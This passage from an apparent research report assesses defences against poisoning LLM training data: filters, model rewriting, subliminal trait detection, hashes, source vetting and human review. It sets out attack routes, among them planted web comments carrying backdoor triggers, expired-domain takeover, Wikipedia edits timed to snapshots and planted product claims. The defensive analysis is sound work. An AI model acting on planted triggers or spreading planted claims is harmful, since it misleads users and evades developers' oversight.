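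A developer can therefore run almost any filter over the whole corpus, or run one that needs little compute over everything and a more demanding one over the documents the first flags. It remains uncertain whether any of these filters would recognise poisoned documents.

### What happened to planted comments

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published the most direct test of how an ordinary filtering pipeline treats planted text. Their analysis, called HalfLife, estimates the chance that a comment someone tries to plant on a random web page ends up in a finished corpus. It multiplies three probabilities:

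P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

They found comments on 3.4% of the Common Crawl pages they checked. To measure the second probability without posting anything to the live web, they took saved copies of such pages and replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words per pair. The text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The team then ran the extracted pages through the filters used for Dolma 3.

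| Filter | Share of arriving pages that it kept |
|---|---|
| Rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| English language | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All three in sequence | 5.5% |

Removing duplicate documents made no difference. The full calculation is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The filters removed nearly 19 in 20 of the pages with planted text, but that figure overstates the protection they offer. When the team left the natural comments in place, only 7.2% of the pages survived, so the filters were removing most of them for reasons that had little to do with the planted text. The English filter, for example, dropped about 60% of the pages that reached it, and it would drop a page in Portuguese regardless of the comments underneath.

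If the planted text caused the entire difference between 5.5% and 7.2%, the filters removed at most about a quarter of the planted comments that would otherwise have survived. Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. Rewording the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly change survival either, as one would expect if the scores depend mainly on the rest of the page.

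These filters score whole documents. A 37-word comment is about 5% of a 750-word document, so even a very strange comment may hardly change the score. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text during extraction, so that developers can apply filters to the comments alone or leave them out. Leaving them out would stop this form of poisoning but also remove useful discussion, such as a reader's correction to a repair guide.

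Filtering makes an attack harder, even if it treats planted and natural comments alike. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting, but a campaign of that size would give website owners many chances to notice it.

The 0.13% could be too high or too low for a particular developer. The team assumed that an attacker could post on every page with comments, although many websites require an account or block automated posts. In its survey of commenting software, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted posts without an account. The survival rates come from a single pipeline, and companies with private corpora may use stricter or looser filters. The result also applies only to comments. Filters could treat a page of entirely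 planted text quite differently, because it has no surrounding article to determine its score.

### Rewriting documents with a model

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This can act as a filter, because the model may omit or change planted text. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed all the quality filters. They planted four kinds of text and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia, one paragraph at a time.

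| Planted text | Pages | Planted text survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| A repeated prompt after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger for answering harmful requests | 300 | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost all the odd strings but kept about two thirds of the claims meant to shift beliefs. This makes sense because a good paraphrase should keep a text's meaning and improve its form. In the third row, the unsafe answers survived in 70% of the documents, though the triggers usually did not. The model could still learn from those answers, but it would no longer associate them with the trigger.

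Rewriting documents with a language model could be a good defence against backdoors that depend on an exact phrase, if the developer can afford it. It would probably cost about as much as using a large model as a judge that writes long answers, because the model has to write a new version of every document. It would also make the claims that survive rewriting harder for human reviewers to notice. A reviewer might be suspicious of a clumsy comment praising one brand of printer, but not of the same claim in encyclopaedic English.

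### Garbage and ordinary-looking text

Standard filters catch some poison. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted text that taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. The method was meant to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data. It worked in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, with planted text making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

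The team then ran an existing NVIDIA quality classifier over the poisoned data. It wasn't designed to find poison, but it rated every planted sample as low quality. The samples were easy to catch, however, because they were jumbles of unrelated words and fragments, and Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that they made no particular effort to hide them. They don't report how many clean documents the classifier also rated as low quality, so its precision and false alarm rate are unknown. They say a perplexity filter would work too, but they report perplexity only for the planted samples, not for ordinary text.

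A quality classifier might well catch many of the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used, too.

Filters did much worse on planted text that looked ordinary. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, added 100 planted examples to 5,040 clean ones in a set of mathematics questions and answers. The planted examples made a model trained on the set more likely to reveal other people's training data. In September 2026 they reported how well three outlier detectors and a language-model judge could find them, using a score called F1:

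F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

F1 is 1 if a filter flags every planted example and nothing else, and it is close to 0 if either precision or the detection rate is. A reviewer with a detection rate of 80% and a precision of 7.5%, as in the example near the beginning of this report, has an F1 of 0.14. The FineWeb-Edu classifier had an F1 of 0.82 on its own task, identifying pages that Llama 3 had rated as educational.

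Furukawa and Oprea ran each of three detectors on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together. Five of these nine tests found no planted examples. A detector called CVDD did best when run on the answers alone, with a precision of 36.9%, a detection rate of 38.8% and an F1 of 0.378. Another detector found 40% of the planted examples, but its precision was only 2%. Since 2% of the examples were planted, flagging examples at random would have been just as precise.

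The language-model judge scored 0.024. It checked whether each example suited the task, answered the question, was safe, and respected privacy and existing safeguards. A planted example could meet all these criteria, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would do if a developer described the attack and asked the model to look for it.

CVDD's F1 of 0.378 would be far lower in a pretraining corpus, even if the detector worked equally well. Its false alarm rate in this test was about 1.3%. At the same detection and false alarm rates, it would flag 97 of the 250 poisoned documents in the example corpus and about 130 million clean ones, giving an F1 of about 0.0000015.

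A developer could still drop everything the detector flagged without having anyone read it. That would remove 1.3% of the corpus and leave 153 poisoned documents, which might or might not be enough for a simple backdoor. A filter that caught 60% of the poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Developers who already discard most of what they crawl could accept many more false alarms to reach that rate. But an attacker who expected to lose 60% of the documents could plant more.

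### Filtering by topic

Filters work much better when developers know what they want to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning about biological threats by removing documents about them from its training data. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. In the main stage of pretraining, 91.58% of documents passed this check, and the team dropped the rest.

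For a shorter final stage of training, they also tried a more selective filter, in which a classifier re-examined the documents that the blocklist had flagged. The classifier was trained on 198,184 examples, some of them labelled by experts. It cleared almost half of the flagged documents, which reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs.

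The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them with questions on related but harmless biology. Models trained on the filtered data did much worse on these questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted efforts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods could withstand. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

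Labels from a language model can also find nearly all the pages on a named subject. *Essential-Web v1.0* tested the label "mathematics" on pages from 42 websites that people had confirmed were mainly about mathematics. The label recovered 98% of those pages while selecting only 0.5% of the whole sample. A simpler classifier had to select 47.9% of the sample to find a similar share of them.

These successes depend on conditions that rarely hold for poisoning. O'Brien and colleagues could describe the unwanted topic, collect thousands of documents about it and accept the loss of harmless biology pages. A developer looking for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger, the behaviour or the subject of the surrounding text. A topic filter is also meant to remove a whole subject, whereas a developer worried about false medical claims wants to keep accurate pages about medicine. The filter could collect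 all the medical pages for a closer check, but a person or another system would then have to decide which claims were false.

If investigators learn what an attacker planted, developers could train a classifier on the known examples, much as they could for an unwanted topic.

### Finding hidden traits in the model

Some planted traits leave no sign that a filter could recognise. Draganov and colleagues found that preferences planted in fine-tuning data survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. They recommend checking the trained model as well as the data.

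In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through unrelated text. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for finding such a trait without knowing in advance what it is. Suppose a teacher model that loves owls writes separate datasets of number lists, news summaries and answers to maths problems. A developer trains a separate copy of the same student model on each dataset and records how its weights change. Each task changes the weights differently, but the preference for owls should change them in much the same way every time.

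The method looks for whatever the changes have in common. For any direction in which the weights can move, it compares how far the copies moved on average with how much they differed from one another:

inconsistency = variance ÷ mean²

Skills should have a high inconsistency, because summarising news and solving equations draw on different abilities. A trait that the teacher passes on through everything it writes should have a low one. The method estimates the trait's direction as:

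û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, and S records how much the copies differed in each direction. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the average change in directions where the copies disagreed. This step is necessary because the average alone may consist mostly of useful skills. Egan and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, the share of the estimate that points away from the trait is at most the square of the ratio of the trait's inconsistency to the skills', apart from small errors. If the trait's inconsistency is a tenth of any skill's, that share is at most about 1%.

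They tested the method on an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with ten kinds of task and several favourite animals. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine. Subtracting that direction from the model's weights removed the preference without harming performance on the tasks they measured. Changing the weights much further along the same direction revealed the preference, because the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Changing them further still made its output incoherent.

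A developer could use this method to check training data bought from a supplier or generated with another company's model. It always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to read what the altered model writes. Egan and colleagues have tested the method on only one model and only with preferences that appear in every context. They leave backdoors to future work.

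The method also identifies only the trait and can't show which documents carry it. It needs several datasets that the developer knows came from the same teacher, and in a web corpus nobody knows which documents share an author. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered among 10 billion, a developer would have to find them before sorting them into datasets for comparison.

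## Controlling where documents come from

Human review and filtering both rely on a document's text. A developer can also decide which sources to trust and keep records showing that each document came from one of them. This takes far less reading, because one decision about a website covers all its pages, but that decision can be wrong for any particular page.

### What a record of origin can prove

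Provenance usually relies on cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing a single comma produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same number. Someone who saved a file's number can recompute it later to check whether the file has changed. A signature adds evidence of who approved that version.

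Neither is evidence that the content is true or harmless. If the page about inkjet printers already had a planted comment when the developer computed its hash, every later check would confirm the poisoned version as the original. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, makes a similar point about content credentials, which are signed records of who made and edited a file. They help people judge whether a file is authentic, but not whether its content is true.

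These records can still make human review more useful. A matching hash shows that a document has not changed since reviewers approved it, so their approval still applies. A record of sources also lets reviewers trace any poisoned document they find back to where it came from.

### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

Some datasets consist only of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever controls an address at the time of download decides what the user receives, even if the dataset's maintainer saw something different when compiling the list. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how easily an attacker could exploit this in ten such datasets.

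A domain's registration expires if its owner stops paying, and anyone can then buy the domain. The team found that less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, and $1,000 would buy control of between 0.02% and 0.79%. Older datasets were more exposed, but even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released. Its creators had spent nearly a year collecting it, so 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

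The researchers bought a few expired domains from each of these datasets, returned error messages instead of images, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on an altered private copy of one dataset, LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of their tests.

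They checked a few thousand domains with changed images and found no sign that anyone had done this for real. By April 2022, 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M hosted at least one image that had changed since the dataset's release, and about 175 million images had changed in total. At ten seconds per image, one person would need about 270 years of full-time work to check them all.

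Hashes remove the need for that work. The maintainer publishes a hash of each original file, and the user's software discards any download whose hash doesn't match. This stops the attack completely if the original was clean, but it also discards files with harmless changes, such as resized pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images that people could still download.

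After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added hash checking to the most popular download tool, but users have to turn it on. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but most of their download scripts did not check them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include hashes.

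Text corpora are less exposed to this attack. Common Crawl distributes the text it saved, so developers don't have to fetch each page again. An attacker can still poison a page before the crawler saves it.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors remove most vandalism quickly, but developers usually train on scheduled copies of the encyclopedia, called snapshots. If a snapshot includes a bad edit, the edit stays in the training corpus even if an editor removes it from the live page ten minutes later.

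When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia's snapshots, the site made them on known dates and copied articles in a predictable order. From 18 months of editing records, the researchers estimated that a well-timed attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits, and they expected that bans and limits on editing would keep attackers below these rates. But the gibberish backdoor needed only 250 documents, a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's millions of articles.

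One proposed defence is to copy articles in random order over a longer period. If editors take an average time Δ to notice vandalism and the snapshot takes time T, this protects a share of articles equal to:

1 − Δ/T

If Δ is 2.5 hours and T is 24 hours, the share is about 90%. The other defence is to delay the snapshot and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. The researchers estimated that editors reverse about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would cut the number left in the snapshot by a factor of five.

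Waiting a day barely inconveniences developers, but someone still has to recognise the bad edit. Small-language editions have fewer editors to do this, and a subtle edit can look valid to all of them. Some hoaxes last for months, so a short delay would not filter them out.

The researchers told Wikipedia about the problem before publishing, and staff at its parent foundation acknowledged it. In May 2025, the NSA, CISA and FBI still described the snapshots as being taken at known times, and recommended the same two defences.

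Neither defence would help with most of a pretraining corpus. Graf and colleagues point out that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3. An ordinary web page has no trusted original to compare with the saved copy and no community of editors to correct it. Pages also change so much for ordinary reasons that a large change is not a useful warning.

### Judging websites instead of pages

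For ordinary web pages, people can judge the website instead of each page. Judging all 33.6 million domains in the June 2026 Common Crawl archive would take 3,100 person-years if each domain took ten minutes, and would cost $84 million at $15 an hour. That is about 1% of the cost of reading the example corpus, and a very rich company could afford it.

A smaller team could start with the largest sites, since text is spread very unevenly. Wikipedia has about 6.7 million documents in Dolma 3, while the average domain in the June archive has about 60 pages. How much of the archive the largest sites cover depends on how quickly size falls with rank. Suppose the nth largest site has a number of pages proportional to:

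1 ÷ n^s

The table gives results for s = 1, a pattern known as Zipf's law, and for a flatter distribution with s = 0.8.

| Sites judged | Person-years | Cost | Pages covered if s = 1 | Pages covered if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | $2,500 | 42% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | $25,000 | 55% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 9 | $250,000 | 68% | 29% |
| 1 million | 93 | $2.5 million | 80% | 48% |

The flatter distribution is probably closer to the truth. With s = 1, the largest site would have 5.6% of all pages, whereas Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Even so, in a year nine people could judge sites that hold more than a quarter of the archive.

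A review that covers a quarter of the pages may catch less than a quarter of the poison, because an attacker can choose where to put it. New websites set up by an attacker would almost certainly be among the many small sites that the team never reached. The developer would then have to keep those sites unexamined or drop them. Keeping only the 100,000 largest sites would remove between a third and 71% of the pages, including those of most small businesses, local clubs and people who write about niche subjects.

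A reviewer can also read only about three pages in ten minutes. That may be plenty to catch a site that exists solely to spread poison, but if one page in 60 is poisoned, a reviewer who opens three at random has a 5% chance of seeing it. Approval can go out of date too. A corpus that combines ten years of archives may include pages from before and after a domain changed hands, so reviewers would have to approve a site for particular dates.

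### Ratings by ordinary readers

Developers might not need experts for this work. In 2019, the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans how much they trusted various news websites and compared the answers with ratings from professional fact-checkers. When they gave equal weight to the two political sides, the average public rating correlated at 0.90 with the fact-checkers', where 1 would be perfect agreement.

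That is much better than the agreement between trained annotators who mark propaganda in individual articles. Part of the difference comes from averaging, which tends to cancel out individual mistakes and political biases. People were also making an easier judgement. According to MIT News, much of the agreement came from the public's general distrust of the more marginal websites. The method would probably work well for ranking false stories lower but less well for choosing the best sources.

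The public's ratings became much less useful when the researchers excluded those from people who did not know a website. People apparently distrusted sites because they had never heard of them, which works for news because most major outlets are well known.

Rating sites this way would work badly for a web corpus. Almost nobody has heard of a typical domain among the 33.6 million, so raters would give low scores to a careful local history site and a new propaganda site alike. The ratings would mostly measure popularity, which software can estimate from links and traffic. The study also covered only American readers and measured trust in news, not whether a site might contain text aimed at language models.

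Crowd ratings are therefore most useful for news sites that many people know. A developer could use them at little cost to decide which outlets specialists should examine more closely.

### Trusted sites that carry strangers' text

A website's good rating applies to the people who run it, but they may not have written everything on it. Some pages include readers' comments, and Graf and colleagues showed that planted comments can pass ordinary filters. The printer page could come from an honest hobbyist with a 15-year record of good advice and still recommend HP because of a stranger's comment.

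Source vetting could protect a malicious comment on an approved site if the developer exempts such sites from stricter checks. An attacker would then gain more by posting there than by building a new site. Reviewers would need to approve the parts of a site separately, for example by accepting a newspaper's articles but not its comments. Visitors write nearly everything on a forum, so a reviewer would have to judge how well its moderators screen posts.

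### Corpora built from chosen sources

A developer can build a corpus only from sources that someone has chosen, instead of removing bad sites from a crawl. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Common Pile v0.1*, a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, court decisions, patents, old books, code and discussion forums.

The Common Pile v0.1 used human review to avoid copyright problems, not poisoning, but it shows how much people can do at the level of sources. The team extracted pages with a Creative Commons licence marker from 52 Common Crawl archives. Many of these were false matches, such as pages where the licence covered only one picture, so people checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept only those where the licence covered everything. They also selected more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand, which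 gave them over 1.1 million videos to transcribe, or about 550 videos per channel on average.

The team also had to decide which licence records to trust. People sometimes republish a work under a licence they have no right to grant, a practice called licence laundering. The researchers left out several collections because they were not confident that the copyright holders had supplied the licence information, and they accept that some mislabelled works may remain. A developer who relied on labels of origin to exclude poisoned documents would also have to decide which labels to trust.

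Restricting sources leaves less text for training. The Common Pile has 7.6 terabytes of text, or roughly 1.7 trillion tokens at 4.5 terabytes per trillion tokens. That is about a sixth of the example corpus and a twelfth of the text used to train JoyAI-LLM Flash. A developer who wanted to train on 10 trillion tokens would have to go through it about six times.

At modest scale, training on such a corpus reduced model quality only slightly. Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. Both were competitive with Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of compute. The Llama models date from 2023, so this result does not show that a developer could build a leading late-2026 model from such a corpus.

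Stricter source choices further reduce the amount of data and the quality of the models trained on it. KL3M, another openly licensed corpus, consists almost entirely of government documents and, at 3 terabytes, is less than half the size of the Common Pile. In a controlled comparison, the Common Pile produced substantially better models than KL3M and two other openly licensed collections.

Openly licensed text can also come from places where almost anyone can post. The Common Pile, for example, includes StackExchange questions and answers, GitHub comments and public chat logs. Its parliamentary records and pre-1929 books are much harder to poison, because an attacker would have to tamper with the archive or the digitisation. A developer worried about poisoning would choose sources by who can write to them, which would produce a different and probably smaller corpus.

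### Tracing an answer back to its sources

If poison gets into a corpus, a record of sources is most useful when someone can connect a strange answer to particular documents. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for the words in a model's answer.

The tool relies on a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. To find a phrase, software opens the index in the middle, sees which half must contain the phrase, and repeats. Even with 10 trillion tokens, it needs only about 43 halvings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, sets out the steps:

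1. Split the model's answer into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, find the longest run of tokens that appears exactly in the corpus.
3. Adjust the ends so that no run breaks a word.
4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.

For an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the matches included "Born on March 30, 1968, in". A person can then open the documents that contain each match. But many pages may share such a phrase, and a match does not prove that the model learned the fact from any one of them. Kandpal and colleagues say that finding the training examples that influenced an answer is an open research problem.

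Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points lower. This measure is 100% if the true source always comes first in the results and 50% if it always comes second. OLMoTrace did worse on the longer passages because every renamed variable split a long match into short pieces that many other documents also contained.

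The tool would therefore have found "vegetative electron microscopy" immediately, provided someone had noticed the phrase in a model's answer. It would be much less useful when a model expresses a planted preference without copying wording from its training documents. It would probably fail on the gibberish backdoor, since a model that produces random text won't necessarily repeat the random text it was trained on.

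Tracing greatly reduces the amount of reading, but people still have to read the matching documents and decide which, if any, is responsible. It also requires the full corpus, so outsiders can trace only models whose training data is public. Commercial developers could index their own corpora for their staff to search.

### What governments recommend

In May 2025, American agencies published *AI Data Security* with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, so the guide mainly addresses organisations that use AI rather than the developers of the largest models.

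Much of the advice concerns record-keeping. Whoever changes a dataset should sign the new version. Developers should keep the data in a signed database that preserves old entries, check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run if the check fails. Software can do most of this after setup. These measures protect against tampering after collection, including by a company's own employees, but not against poison already in the data when it was collected.

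Other recommendations require much more human judgement. Maintainers of datasets that list web addresses should download the files again from time to time, then remove anything that has changed or flag it for review. LAION-400M alone has 175 million changed images, so removal is the only realistic choice for most of them.

The agencies also want dataset creators to certify, to the best of their ability, that their data contained no malicious or inaccurate material at publication. Reading documents at random could hardly support that certification, since reviewers would need to read 120 million documents to be 95% sure of finding any poison in the example corpus. The guidance also suggests that buyers ask for a weaker certification that the data is free of *known* compromised material. A supplier could check that by searching for listed sites and phrases.

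The NSA, CISA and FBI describe judgements about which domains to trust in web crawls as "ad-hoc and insufficient". Following a suggestion by Carlini and colleagues, they recommend trusting content only when it appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to poison many of them. This could work for common facts and for captions of popular images. But the rule would remove the printer page, which nobody else has written, and could favour the Pravda network, which publishes similar material on hundreds of sites. Someone would have to find out which websites were independent.

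The agencies advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they cannot check properly, until there are better ways to establish trust. They also accept that no precise method of filtering at this scale exists yet, and call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor". A developer who followed the advice strictly would have to give up most of the text that current models train on.

### Public summaries in the European Union

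Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. The deadline for models already on the market by then is August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires companies to name large public datasets, describe their web crawling, and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content collected. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, smaller companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Companies must update the summary every six months if they train the model on more data.

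The main aim is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, but investigators could also compare the lists with known propaganda sites. They would then not need to search the training data, as DFRLab had to with Common Crawl, to see whether a company had used a site. A site with more than ten times the average amount of text always falls within the top 10%, so any propaganda site that large would have to appear on a full list.

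The summaries would reveal much less about small amounts of poison. An attacker who spread 250 documents over 250 minor websites could easily stay below the cutoff, and for planted comments, the summaries would show only the names of the sites that carried them. Companies also do not have to list individual documents, disclose the exact mix of sources, or name private datasets obtained from others unless those datasets are publicly known. The European Commission says its AI Office will not check work by work whether a company used particular content.

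Few companies had complied in the first months. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only four summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One author scored each document on up to 242 points and another checked the scores. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, received 93% for transparency, and Microsoft's document 33%. Outsiders cannot compare a summary with a private corpus, so the scores measure only how clearly and fully a company filled in the form.

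The search took place before the EU could punish anyone for missing summaries. Since 2 August 2026, companies have risked fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August.

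## An estimate of what human screening would catch

The estimate below covers the example corpus, with its 250 poisoned documents, in three cases that differ mainly in what the attacker planted.

| Assumption | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Gibberish after a trigger | Readable but slightly odd | Well-written false claims |
| Location | One website, already on a list of suspect sites | Scattered over ordinary websites | Scattered over ordinary websites |
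| Readers' detection rate | 90% | 30% | 4% |
| Readers' false alarm rate | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Filter's detection rate | 90% | 38.8% | 1% |
| Filter's false alarm rate | 0.01% | 1.3% | 1% |
| Chance that someone notices the model misbehaving | 100% | 10% | 0% |

Nobody has measured how often readers notice gibberish in a web corpus. The 90% is close to the 92% of mislabelled images that reviewers found for Zeng and colleagues, although those reviewers also flagged 9% of the clean images. The middle rates are based on students who searched film reviews for planted sentences. The students found about 47% of those sentences in the attacks that worked, and flagged 6% of the sentences that read almost like ordinary ones. If they became more cautious because poison was rare, and flagged only 2% of clean documents, they would detect about 30% of the poisoned ones with the same sensitivity. The unfavourable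 rates come from readers who tried to spot Wikipedia hoaxes.

The middle filter uses the rates of the best outlier detector that Furukawa and Oprea tested, and the unfavourable filter does no better than chance. The favourable filter is an optimistic guess. The 10% chance that someone notices a misbehaving model is also an optimistic guess, because no data exist on how often this happens.

Reading every document in the corpus would take 290,000 person-years. The estimate gives sampling, triage and source vetting 29 person-years each, or about $790,000 each. That is enough time to read a million documents or to spend ten minutes on each of 315,000 websites. The results are averages.

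| Form of review | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading everything | 225 | 75 | 10 |
| Reading a random sample | Less than 1 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| Reading what filters flag | About 200 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| Vetting sources | 250 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| Investigating after a model misbehaves | 250, after training | About 7, after training | 0 |

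If reviewers read every document, 25 poisoned documents would remain in the favourable case, 175 in the middle case and 240 in the unfavourable case. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, so 25 would probably be harmless, but nobody has tested 175.

Triage does badly in the middle case because the filter flags 130 million clean documents along with 97 poisoned ones, and the reviewers have time to read only a million of them. The favourable result depends on the filter flagging only 0.01% of clean documents. If it flagged 1%, reviewers would find about two poisoned documents instead of 200.

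Source vetting catches all of the poisoned documents if the attacker used a listed website. Otherwise it catches almost none, because a reviewer who opens three pages of a site with hundreds of pages is unlikely to open a poisoned one. The middle estimate for investigations is the 10% chance that someone notices a problem, times the 58% success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, times the 50% of documents that we assume a successful investigator recovers. This estimate is an average, and in most cases investigators would find nothing.

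### Why almost every flag would be false

Suppose reviewers read the whole corpus, catching 70% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. The 70% allows for the rarity of poison, since Caruso and colleagues report that low prevalence alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. The reviewers would flag 175 poisoned documents and about 500 million clean ones, so about one flag in 2.9 million would be correct. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.01%, far lower than any reviewer in the experiments achieved on text, only about one flag in 5,700 would be correct.

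A developer could accept this and drop everything the reviewers flagged, since most developers could do without 5% of the corpus. Precision matters more if the developer wants to learn from the flagged documents. One confirmed poisoned document could help the developer find the rest or warn other developers, but nobody could pick it out from 2.9 million documents flagged by mistake.

More rounds of reading would help if every reader judged independently. Each round would keep 70% of the poisoned documents and 5% of the clean ones, multiplying the odds that a remaining document is poisoned by 14. Starting from one in 40 million, it would take seven rounds before poisoned documents outnumbered clean ones. About 21 poisoned documents and 8 clean ones would then be left, and the reviewers would have wrongly cleared the other 229 poisoned ones.

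In practice, readers tend to raise the same false alarms, because a page of product codes or bad machine translation looks odd to everyone. Gartlehner and colleagues (2020), in *Single reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent relevant studies*, had 280 people judge whether summaries of scientific papers were relevant to a literature review. Single readers wrongly kept 20.8% of the irrelevant summaries, and pairs wrongly kept 31.3%. If a pair kept a summary whenever either reader did, then when one reader wrongly kept a summary, the other had about a 50% chance of keeping it too. At that rate, a second round of review would clear only about half of the 500 million false alarms.

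### What a second reader changes

A second reader can reduce misses or false alarms, depending on how the developer combines their decisions. If the developer drops a document when either reader flags it, and the readers' errors are independent, the detection rate rises from 70% to 91% and the false alarm rate from 5% to nearly 10%. If both readers have to flag it, the detection rate falls to 49% and the false alarm rate to 0.25%.

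The gain in detection is smaller if both readers miss the same documents. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, devised a way to measure this by showing people each display twice. Let P₁ and P₂ be the miss rates on the first and second showing, and P₁₂ the share of targets that people missed both times. If misses are random, P₁₂ equals P₁ × P₂. If people always miss the same targets, it equals the smaller of P₁ and P₂. In between, the share of targets that a searcher cannot find at all is:

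d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) ÷ (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

When people looked for a white letter T on a plain grey background, their misses were almost entirely random, but on a mottled background resembling a mammogram, they tended to miss the same faint letters twice.

The same formula can be used to roughly compare one reader with two. In the study of scientific summaries, single readers found 86.6% of the relevant summaries and pairs found 97.5%, close to the 98.2% expected if the two readers' misses were independent. These figures give a d of about 1%.

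Mammograms gave a much worse result. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, examined 257,671 Danish mammograms that two radiologists had read independently, with a third settling disagreements. The first reader detected 63.7% of cancers and the full procedure 73.9%. Two equally good readers with independent misses would have detected 86.8%, so d is about 24%. This estimate probably overstates how often readers overlook the same visible cancer. The third radiologist may have rejected some correct detections, and the misses include cancers diagnosed up to two years later, some of which may not have been visible on the original mammogram.

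Gibberish is probably more like the relevant summaries, and a plausible false claim is probably more like the faint letters. Suppose a single reader misses 75 of the 250 poisoned documents. If the misses are random, a second reader cuts the number missed to about 23. But suppose 50 of the documents look harmless to everyone, and each reader misses a random 25 of the other 200. Then a second reader only cuts the number from 75 to about 53, and adding more readers can't bring it below 50.

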